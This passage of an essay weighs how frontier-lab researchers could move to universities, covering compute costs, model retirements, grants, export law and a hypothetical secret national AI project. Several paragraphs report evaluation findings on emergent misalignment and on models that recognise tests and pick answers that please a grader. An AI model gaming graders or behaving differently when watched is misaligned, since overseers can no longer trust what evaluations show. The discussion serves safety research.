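OpenAI is closing the public fine-tuning service that Betley's team used. According to its schedule, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and from January 6, 2027, nobody will be able to create a new fine-tuning job. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions from the API on January 14, 2027, after which outsiders will be unable to re-examine the models in which Betley's team found the effect. It will remove the released version of o3 earlier, on December 11, 2026.

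OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it can retire preview models with two weeks' notice, and it announced GPT-4o's retirement date only three months ahead. All of these periods are short compared with a PhD. Customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model through the sales team, but a student is unlikely to be able to afford it.

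Hosting services withdraw open models too. Jetstream's *Inference Service Overview* records that the service, which runs open models for researchers, removed DeepSeek R1 in May 2026 and Llama 4 Scout in October. But researchers can download the weights of either model and continue their work elsewhere. For a study that other people may want to repeat in five years, this is a better reason than price to choose open weights.

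Terms of service create a risk for researchers personally. They commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which researchers have to do to test them. A company can close a researcher's account and, in theory, sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows disclosure rules, and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. An independent body such as a university would help decide who qualifies. The proposal relies on voluntary promises, and a promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account stays closed. Open weights avoid the problem of suspension, though their licences can carry conditions.

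Testing agents also costs much more than testing answers, so money matters again for researchers who study them. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, a study that needed 30 such attacks from each of three models would cost $90,000, enough for more than a thousand fine-tuning runs of the kind that revealed emergent misalignment. The $16,000 of OpenAI access that one group requested through NAIRR would pay for 16 such attacks.

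### Models that stay inside the company

The estimates of how far open models lag leave out models that labs have not released. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training an internal model that later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. By September 21 the model had also solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, while the company was still working out how to handle wider deployment, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. In early October the company published a broad range of results from an internal frontier model, including proofs and research details, but did not release the model.

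Outsiders could check those proofs line by line, but they could not test whether the model that wrote them would deceive a supervisor or cheat when it could not find a proof. The failures of a lab's strongest model matter most, and for weeks or months the lab's staff and the people they invite may be the only ones able to look for them. If the model were part of a classified project, access would stay restricted permanently.

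### Whether findings on weaker models carry over

The o3 experiment is also the best argument against relying on weaker models. Someone with only the early checkpoint would have measured a gap of 16 points and might reasonably have concluded that the model gave little weight to its grader. They could not have predicted from that result that the gap would be 78 points later in the same run. A model that doesn't understand its own situation will pass a test for any failure that depends on that understanding.

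Much academic work is open to this criticism. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on a general-knowledge test where guessing scores 25 percent. Far better open models existed by then, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of running them. Small open models have improved a great deal since the 2024 survey, but many academics probably still study whatever fits on one GPU.

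Defenders of such work can point to emergent misalignment, which has appeared in GPT-4o, in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning and in several families of open models. The size of the effect has been less consistent across models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that bad training on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produced misalignment that covered a broad range of content but occurred at a low rate. Someone who had measured only those models would have found the problem but underestimated how bad it could be.

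So if researchers find a failure in a weak model, they have good reason to look for it in a strong one, but a weak model's good behaviour is almost no evidence of how a strong model will behave. Percentages measured on one seldom hold for the other.

Access to the strongest model through an API doesn't solve the problem either. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognizing a conflict between grader and user as a test and choosing the answer that would look good. A tester who sees only the answer may record it as honest behaviour. With a slightly older open model, researchers can change what it believes or read its activations to check whether the good behaviour is genuine. For questions about motives, full access to a model six months behind may be more useful than API access to the latest one.

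Methods developed on open models carry over to other models better than measurements do. The belief-planting technique works on gpt-oss-120b, so a university group could have developed it there for a few dollars a run. The group could then have offered it to a lab with better checkpoints, much as Muon's inventors left the large runs to Moonshot. A group can also repeat a test on a series of increasingly strong open models to see whether the failure grows. Thinking Machines' grant programme lists an open question about which of these safety trends can be extrapolated and where they break down.

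## Taking a university post and running a group

A researcher with a suitable problem still needs a university job, and then compute, students and money. American departments usually hire permanent staff once a year. Applications tend to close between November and January, interviews run into the spring, and new professors start in the summer or autumn. PhD students apply in December for the following autumn. Someone who decides in December 2026 to leave a lab could become a professor in September 2027, choose students that winter and see them arrive in September 2028, 21 months after the decision. By then, the professor's knowledge of the old lab's methods will be at least a year old. Taking over a colleague's students or hiring a postdoc would be faster.

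### Finding a post

Four kinds of post are open to someone leaving a lab:

- **Tenure-track professors** teach, supervise PhD students and apply for grants in their own name. A junior professor has about six years to earn tenure, which is a permanent post. Universities sometimes give experienced researchers tenure on arrival.
- **Research professors and research scientists** teach little or nothing, but their salaries usually depend on grants. If the grants run out, so does the job.
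- **Institute fellows** have a fixed term, often two or three years, at a centre such as the Kempner Institute. They may get good access to its machines but often cannot take on PhD students.
- **Part-time or visiting affiliates** have another employer. They may get a cluster account, but seldom the right to lead a grant.

Most tenure-track vacancies are for junior professors. In 2025 computing departments tried to fill 388 posts for assistant professors, 46 for associate professors and 43 for full professors, plus 31 for researchers off the tenure track, according to CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of the Taulbee Survey. About a quarter of the tenure-track posts stayed empty. The most common reason departments gave for not filling posts of any kind, at 46 percent, was that candidates had turned down offers. A strong candidate therefore has some bargaining power.

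Lab researchers may look like weak candidates because hiring committees count papers. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) matched about 150,000 computer science authors with their online job histories. Five years after joining one of six big technology firms, researchers were publishing about 57 percent less than expected from a comparison with new tenure-track professors. The six firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which may publish even less of their staff's work. A famous result can make up for a short list of papers, but a researcher whose best work is secret can't show it to a committee.

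### Negotiating compute and hiring people

A new professor receives a start-up package, which is money from the university for equipment, students and other costs until grants arrive, typically within about three years. Universities seldom publish these sums, so candidates have to work out what they need. The table estimates the costs of two small groups. It assumes that a PhD student costs twice the stipend once the university adds tuition and insurance, and that an engineer costs $200,000 a year with benefits. The stipend of about $40,000 comes from Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

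| Yearly cost | Group testing pretraining methods | Group studying finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Three PhD students | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| One engineer | $200,000 | – |
| Compute | $384,000 (16 rented H100s) | $50,000 |
| Total | $824,000 | $290,000 |

Over three years, the first group would need about $2.5 million and the second about $870,000. No plausible package would pay for building a leading model. Whether an ordinary offer is enough can therefore depend on the research problem, so candidates should choose one before they negotiate.

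The form of the compute matters as well as the amount. A machine that a university buys for a new professor in 2027 will be six years old at the tenure decision, and Cambridge replaced its national AI machine after 15 months of service. A yearly compute budget would hold its value better. If the university offers time on a shared cluster instead, it would help the candidate to get the guaranteed share in writing, since per-user limits can leave a group with little compute even on a large cluster.

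Finding students is easier than paying them. North American computing departments reported about 47,000 PhD applications and made about 6,000 offers in 2025, according to CRA's *Doctoral Programs*. But among departments that report every year, the number of new computer science PhD students fell 15 percent from the year before. Nearly two-thirds of new students came from abroad, so visa rules can also leave a new group short of people. A typical department awards 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor each year. If a doctorate takes six years, that means fewer than three students per professor, although popular AI groups can be much larger.

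Engineers are harder to attract because universities cannot match the labs' pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2021 the top 1 percent in industry earned about $1.94 million, while the top 1 percent in academia earned $392,000 (in 2015 dollars). The gap had grown fivefold since 2001. A former lab employee may accept such a pay cut on principle, but can't count on finding engineers who will do the same.

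### Winning grants

NSF grants have become harder for newcomers to win. Allen and Taufer report that in fiscal 2025 NSF's total funding held steady, but the agency made about 20 percent fewer new grants and funded 19 percent of proposals, down from 26 percent. Those figures imply that researchers submitted about 10 percent more proposals. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. But NSF would also make fewer new grants from the same funding if it paid more multi-year grants in full at the start, so one year's figures aren't enough to establish the cause.

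Suppose a typical grant for one professor is $600,000 over three years, or $200,000 a year before the university deducts its overheads. The group that studies finished models would need one or two such grants at a time, and the methods group about four. At a 19 percent success rate, the first group would have to write about eight proposals every three years and the second about 22. At the old rate of 26 percent, they would have needed about six and 16 proposals. A good researcher will beat the average, and foundations and companies also give grants, but 22 proposals in three years would leave little time for research.

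New professors are also losing support. NSF's Research Initiation Initiative, which funded early-career computing faculty outside the richest universities, is inactive. The Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, but the first deadline came about six weeks later. An established team with partners and administrators could meet that deadline, but it was probably too soon for someone still setting up a group. Compute alone is easier to get because NSF's ACCESS programme quickly approves small requests for time on shared machines, though the programme's current award ends in 2027.

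### Who moves, and in which direction

Most AI researchers who leave universities do so before they become professors. Of 459 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 (63 percent) took jobs in industry and 145 (32 percent) in academia, according to the data in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). (The report's text gives industry's share as 65 percent, apparently because it leaves out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations.) In 2022, by the same measure, 70.7 percent went into industry and 20 percent into academia, according to an earlier edition.

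The number of AI PhDs going to industry barely changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number going to academia nearly doubled, which the 2026 index presents as a challenge to the idea of a "brain drain". But newer figures for computing as a whole suggest that the shift may not have lasted. Among departments that report every year, academia's share of new PhDs fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, while industry's rose from 55 to 61 percent, according to CRA.

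Far fewer professors leave. Gofman and Jin counted 221 at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year, according to a summary in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Gofman and Jin found that students at the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money, most plausibly because they had learned less about AI. If losing a professor harms students that much, they might benefit a good deal from gaining one who has worked at a frontier lab, though the study didn't test this. Teaching could also influence frontier labs, since so many students go on to work in industry. A professor who objects to a lab's project would have to accept that some of those students may join it.

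Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed 60,701 researchers, of whom about 8 percent switched to industry. Those who switched gained citations at first, but the gain faded. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited researchers at leading institutions were the most likely to leave and that their work tended to become less novel afterwards. Studies like these rely on publications, so they can't track people who stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues avoided this problem by using employment records. They found that researchers who left academia permanently wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and received several times as many patents. A researcher who moves from industry to a university might publish more, but the effect does not necessarily reverse.

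There is much less evidence about moves from industry to universities. Jurowetzki and colleagues chart moves in both directions and call the return flow "non-trivial", but they don't analyse the people who returned. Akcigit and colleagues calculate a rate only for exits from academia, although their records could probably show returns too. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's report said that 13 percent of new AI faculty came from industry in 2019 and that the share declined after that.

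The best recent count comes from the Taulbee Survey. Computing departments reported the previous employment of 414 people they hired in 2025, and 55 of them, again 13 percent, came from industry. Based on the numbers in the survey's commentary, about 25 of the 218 new assistant professors appear to have come from industry. That is nearly half of the 55, which conflicts with the commentary's description of these hires as concentrated off the tenure track. In the same year, departments lost only 20 faculty members to non-academic jobs.

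In computing as a whole, more people may now be moving from industry to university departments than leaving faculty posts for industry. The comparison is rough, because the hires include postdocs and lecturers, different departments answered the two questions, and "industry" covers far more than frontier labs. Still, the 25 assistant professors show that the move is possible. No study seems to have measured what happens to people who make it, such as how much compute they get, whether labs use their work, or how many return to industry.

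### Researchers who made the move

Kaiming He is probably the recent example whose work has most influenced today's models. At Microsoft Research Asia, he co-developed residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This made very deep networks much easier to train, and nearly all large language models now use the idea. He worked at Facebook AI Research from 2016 to 2024 and joined MIT as an associate professor in February 2024, according to MIT's *Kaiming He*. He now has tenure and also works part-time at Google DeepMind, according to his page, *Kaiming He 何恺明*. MIT does not appear to have published what compute it offered him. His group at MIT has thanked Google in its papers for free use of its AI chips, so even one of the strongest candidates a university could hire has relied partly on a company for compute.

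Saining Xie left Facebook AI Research for New York University in early 2023. Around that time, Xie and Bill Peebles, a Berkeley student who had interned at Meta, published the diffusion transformer, a design for generating images. OpenAI later built on the design for its video model Sora, but the work had begun at Meta. In 2026 Xie became chief science officer of AMI Labs, a start-up founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

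Other researchers had a university post to return to. Akcigit and colleagues note that Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI at Google Cloud. She returned in 2018, helped found Stanford HAI, and co-founded the company World Labs in 2024. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto led a team at Anthropic that tested models for dangerous behaviour. After returning to Toronto, he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles. The essay required no GPUs. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years at OpenAI working on watermarks, hidden statistical signals that identify a model's text. He then went back to Austin, where much of his work is mathematical.

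He, Xie and Li all took on new company roles after moving, while Duvenaud and Aaronson could continue with work that needed little compute. This fits the costs of the different kinds of research, but five people are too few to generalize from. All of them had strong reputations before they moved, and three never had to look for a post. Public records would not show a less famous engineer who applied to 20 departments without success, or a professor who ran out of compute and quietly changed subject. None of the five is known to have left a company to avoid a secret project.

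### Dual appointments

Kaiming He's arrangement is a common way to get around the compute gap. *When the A.I. Professor Leaves, Students Suffer, Study Says* (Metz, 2019) reports that 68 of the 221 professors Gofman and Jin counted, nearly a third, kept part-time roles at their universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income comes from second jobs. The true share is higher, because their records miss most consulting.

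In a typical arrangement, a professor spends a day or more each week at a company, running experiments on its chips, seeing which methods work at scale, and perhaps bringing students in as interns. On campus, the professor can teach and can publish work that the company doesn't control. For someone who wants to invent methods, the arrangement provides both the compute to test an idea and an up-to-date baseline to compare it with. It can also allow a professor to help build a leading model.

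A part-time job at the company would not suit someone who left because of its project. The compute that makes the job attractive also runs the project, and a part-time employee still contributes to the company's work. If the company moved its frontier research into a classified programme, the professor would have to get a clearance or lose access to the most useful part of the job. Students without clearances could not join the classified work. A group that had built its research around the company's machines might then have to stop partway through a study.

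The same researcher could look for a part-time role at an organization outside the project, such as Ai2 or a company that develops open-weight models. Those organizations have less compute than a frontier lab, but far more than most professors. The researcher could also seek free credits from a cloud company, which wouldn't make them an employee. In either case, the group should be able to continue its main research on the university's own chips if the outside help ends.

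## Allowing for a classified national project

A researcher who left a lab to avoid a secret government programme would still rely on the government for grants, shared computers and permission to publish. No such programme is known to exist, so we can only guess how it would treat universities, although the laws and budgets it could use are already in place.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the national project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, perhaps triggered by a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, dates the essay to June 4, 2024, and questions the assumptions behind its timeline. The forecast window has only just opened, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. The White House now has an AI task force, but the labs are still private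 companies that compete with each other and sell to the public. On October 30, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, was still calling on the government to nationalize them, which it has not done.

The government may never take over frontier AI research. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, but the government mostly just buys them. Nationalizing an industry is expensive, and a government can keep secrets without doing so. This is a good argument against a takeover of the whole AI industry, but a weaker one against a project that takes only the most advanced research. Aschenbrenner also expects civilian AI to end up in private hands, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

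If a project did begin, it could affect a university researcher's compute, their knowledge of what the leading models can do, and their legal freedom to work and publish.

### Compute

Aschenbrenner's plan is to "use every GPU we can find", which, taken literally, includes the GPUs on campuses. But a national project would gain almost nothing by taking the 1,360 newest federal chips available through NAIRR, because they equal less than a tenth of one percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet.

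Donations are more vulnerable. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia are among NAIRR's partners, according to Government Executive, and all three could become part of a national project or supply it. They could stop contributing without breaking any promise. The government could also redirect time on its own machines by not renewing allocations, which last a year at most.

The Defense Production Act could affect researchers who rent computing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* explains that the act lets the executive branch compel companies to accept defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. The government might in effect ban frontier training runs outside its project by monopolizing the necessary computing. University runs are far too small to be the target, but universities would pay more if the project took much of the rental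 market. If the price of an H100-hour doubled, the small group that tests pretraining methods would need about $1.2 million a year instead of the $824,000 calculated in the previous section, and the group that studies finished models would need $340,000 instead of $290,000.

Chips that a university has bought with private money would be the safest. Machines abroad would be outside the American project's control, though the governments of those countries could reclaim them.

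### Knowledge of the frontier

University researchers keep up with the labs through published papers, released models and people who move between the two. A classified project could cut off all three. The papers might stop even before the project started. Aschenbrenner recalls that Leo Szilard's early appeals for secrecy about nuclear fission were mocked. But by 1940 American physicists were voluntarily holding back papers on the subject, two years before the army took over the work.

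The labs already keep their best training methods secret, so a classified project would only increase the secrecy that someone who invents methods already faces. The project's staff could still read every university paper and use whatever they liked. A professor could therefore still influence the strongest models, though one who had refused to join the project would have mixed feelings about that.

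Researchers who study and test models would lose more. No government can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but those models would become outdated. Allen and Taufer estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles every five months. At that rate, frontier models two years after releases stopped would use 28 times as much training compute as a model that had matched the frontier when they stopped. The o3 experiment showed how misleading an earlier version of a model can be about a later one, even within the same training run.

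Foreign developers might keep publishing models. The leading open-weight model for cybersecurity in October was already Chinese, so American academics could have better access to Chinese models than to American ones. That access would keep their skills current and let them study strong models, though not the ones inside the project. It would depend on both governments continuing to allow it.

### What the law permits today

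American policy on university research rests on NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires the government to control federally funded fundamental research, the government has to classify the work, and the funding agency should decide whether to do so before making the award. In principle, a professor may publish any of this research that is not classified.

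The directive has several gaps. Agencies must periodically review existing grants, so a project could become classified after it starts. The rule against other restrictions exempts those "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Because the directive is presidential policy, another president could replace it without asking Congress.

Opinion on the policy was divided at the time. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed it as a milestone after nearly a decade of argument, while *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* found a loophole that could allow renewed control. The policy has lasted better than the critics feared. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008 and again in a 2010 memo, which the Federation of American Scientists (2010) published, but it has never been tested by a national AI project.

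Research without federal money is harder to classify. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret as soon as it exists, whoever paid for the work, but Congress has passed no similar law for AI.

#### Sharing technology with foreign nationals

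If a professor in an American laboratory shares controlled technology with a foreign student, even in conversation, export control law treats it as an export to the student's country, known as a "deemed export". This matters in computing departments, where most new PhD students come from abroad.

The Export Administration Regulations mainly cover civilian technology that also has military uses. They exempt technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are intended for publication. A paper doesn't have to be accepted by a journal to qualify, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, which make a separate exception for encryption code.

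The exemption covers research results, but controlled technology that someone gives a researcher for use in a project stays controlled, according to the rule's text (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). If a company lends a professor unpublished training code that is on the control list, the professor may need a licence to show it to some foreign students, even though those students could freely read the eventual paper. Results also lose the exemption if the researcher or sponsor decides to keep them confidential. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that a project loses the exemption if it accepts limits on team members' citizenship or a sponsor's right to approve publications. A former lab employee who brings a company partnership to campus should therefore check the contract for such terms.

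Stricter rules cover weapons. Under them, teaching a foreign national how to design or develop a "defense article" counts as a controlled service, even if done only orally, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020). Published information and the general principles commonly taught in universities are exempt.

The government has already tried to control AI models this way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule did not apply to open-weight models, and no university model would have come close to the threshold. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

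#### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research as well as government work. If a defence agency judges that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office can order the applicant to keep it secret. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it repeatedly. The applicant can ask for compensation. An applicant who breaks the order can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force.

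The orders apply to inventions in patent applications, so they normally don't affect a researcher who posts a paper and never seeks a patent. University patent offices often prefer to file before publication, so it is worth agreeing with them early on whether to file.

A future government could tighten each of these rules, though different people would have to act. The changes in the table are hypothetical.

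| Rule | What a government could change | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Require review of AI papers from federally funded projects | The president |
| Classification of private research | Make some AI methods secret whoever paid for them, as with nuclear weapons | Congress |
| Export controls on civilian technology | Control unpublished weights and training methods, or narrow the research exemption | The Commerce Department |
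| Export controls on weapons | Add some AI systems to the list of weapons | The State Department |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Issue more orders on AI patents | Defence agencies and the Patent Office |

Any broad ban on publishing would probably face a First Amendment challenge in court. A professor might win, but if the case took three years, most of the research it concerned would be out of date by then.

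### Control through funding

The government could also influence university research without restricting publication, because it pays for so much of the work. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule on federal grants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *This Proposed Rule Could Change American Science Forever* (2026). The rule would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026).

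The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) says that senior appointees or their designees would check whether every competitive award advanced the president's policy priorities before it became final, and that nobody would review their decisions. This sounds more like a power to veto successful proposals than to pick winners, but a veto would be enough to stop a grant to a critic of a national AI project.

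Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the change as a response to a decline in groundbreaking proposals and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. The Federation of American Scientists partly agrees with his diagnosis, saying that merit review has become slow and risk-averse. But hardly anyone outside the administration seems to support the change. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). It would also restrict international collaboration, according to Song's *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026).

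The rule is not in force. Congress barred the administration from finalizing it through December 11, 2026, and by mid-November had not yet decided whether to extend the block, according to Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026).

Meanwhile, under the existing rules, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That would pay for more than 2,300 grants of $600,000.

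AI may have gained from this. In August, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on a *Nature* article, said that NSF had put $1 billion into a central account, mostly for a programme on "grand research challenges" such as AI and advanced materials. NSF had also begun paying most new grants in full upfront. Partly for these reasons, it was on course to make about 6,100 new grants in the fiscal year, 30 percent fewer than the year before and the fewest since the early 1980s. If the number of proposals held steady, the success rate would fall from 19 percent to about 13 percent, and the group testing pretraining methods would need to write about 31 proposals every three years instead of 22.

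#### The $5 billion for AI in science

In July 2026 the government promised more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. More than 15 agencies will contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kratsios told Congress on the same day that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, which suggests that much of the $5 billion reflects a change in what the government funds.

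Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in the first round, according to GovCon Wire. But the department chose from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, so only about one in 18 succeeded. It is contributing over $250 million to the projects, according to AIP, an average of about $900,000 each. As with most of NAIRR's focus areas, the money is for using AI in science, not for studying the models themselves.

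The Pentagon expects to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years. If the pledge also covers both years, that is nearly a third of it. A researcher who wants to avoid military AI would have to check which agency funds a grant. The White House science office has also urged the government to move research money from universities to individual scientists and "AI-ready systems", which could make a university job less useful for getting funding.

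This means a government that wanted universities to cooperate with a secret AI project could offer or withhold large sums without passing a new law, though none of it was designed for that purpose.

### Universities that run classified laboratories

Some universities already do secret work. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, and Johns Hopkins runs the Applied Physics Laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project and still helps manage it, along with Lawrence Livermore. The Pentagon's share of the Genesis Mission includes a biosecurity project with Livermore. The government might well ask one of these universities to host or staff part of a national AI project.

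Most researchers at such universities need no clearance, because the secret work usually happens at separate sites. MIT, for example, keeps classified research off its main campus. A professor there could refuse to take part in a project at Lincoln Laboratory, but would still work for the institution that ran it. Researchers who object to the project on moral grounds may find that connection too close, while those who only want to publish may not mind.

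Candidates can ask a university whether it allows classified research on campus, whether professors may decline it without harming their chances of tenure, and whether any computing they are promised belongs to a defence contract.

### The cryptographers and the NSA

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, faced competition from academics for the first time. Its officials claimed that the NSA alone had the legal authority to fund cryptography research. The National Science Foundation found no such law and kept funding the research, but let the NSA comment on proposals.

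In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. Three MIT researchers followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system. That summer an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that discussing such work at an international conference could break the arms-export rules. Stanford promised to defend Hellman, who gave the talk himself to protect his students. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within a few months after protests. The same year, the Justice Department concluded that using the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

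The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then pressed for a way to review papers before publication. A committee of academics and officials agreed in 1981 on a voluntary system. Authors could send papers to the NSA and were free to refuse any changes it asked for. Davida, who sat on the committee, objected even to this voluntary system.

Open research stayed relevant. RSA and Diffie and Hellman's method became the basis of internet security, although the secret agencies were ahead in some respects. British government cryptographers had discovered public-key methods by 1974 but kept them secret until 1997. The NSA and IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, about 15 years before academics published it. The academics had repeated earlier work, but their version was the one that banks and software companies could use.

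This is an encouraging precedent for AI theory and efficient algorithms. FlashAttention and DPO came from university groups with a few chips, and a secret project could hardly stop similar work. But Diffie and Hellman needed almost no compute, so the NSA couldn't have stopped them by restricting it. Testing a pretraining method takes thousands of GPU-hours, which a government could make scarce without censoring any papers.

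The analogy is weaker still for people who study models. Academic cryptographers could attack DES, the government's own standard cipher, because the government had published it. University researchers would have no such access to a model kept inside a classified facility. Cryptographers were also free to publish papers, but until 2000 they might need an export licence to post strong encryption software online. A future government could restrict AI weights in the same way while leaving papers free.

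### Could secrecy make open research more valuable?

If the best-funded researchers joined a secret project, those who stayed outside would have less competition. Hospitals, courts and small companies would still use AI and need someone to explain its failures in public. Students would need teachers who knew how modern models work, and journals would need reviewers. A former lab employee might have more influence on this public work than they had as one of several hundred people at a lab.

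The government might value open research too. Reagan's Cold War directive called the free exchange of ideas "a vital component" of American science. When the government needed to replace the DES cipher in the late 1990s, it held a public competition and chose a design by two Belgian researchers. The NSA later approved the winning design, AES, for top-secret information. Officials trusted it partly because outsiders from around the world had tried to break it and failed. A government that depended on a single AI project would have a similar reason to want independent people to look for flaws in that project.

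But outsiders could test AES because its complete design was public. To allow similar testing, a national project would have to publish its models or let outsiders query them, and both would expose what it was trying to protect. One compromise is to give a few academics security clearances, as the Pentagon has done since 1960 with JASON, a group of scientific advisers. A cleared professor could test the strongest models while keeping a university job. They would also have a lifelong duty not to reveal what they learned, and might need the government's approval before publishing related work, so someone who had left to avoid secrecy would be accepting it again.
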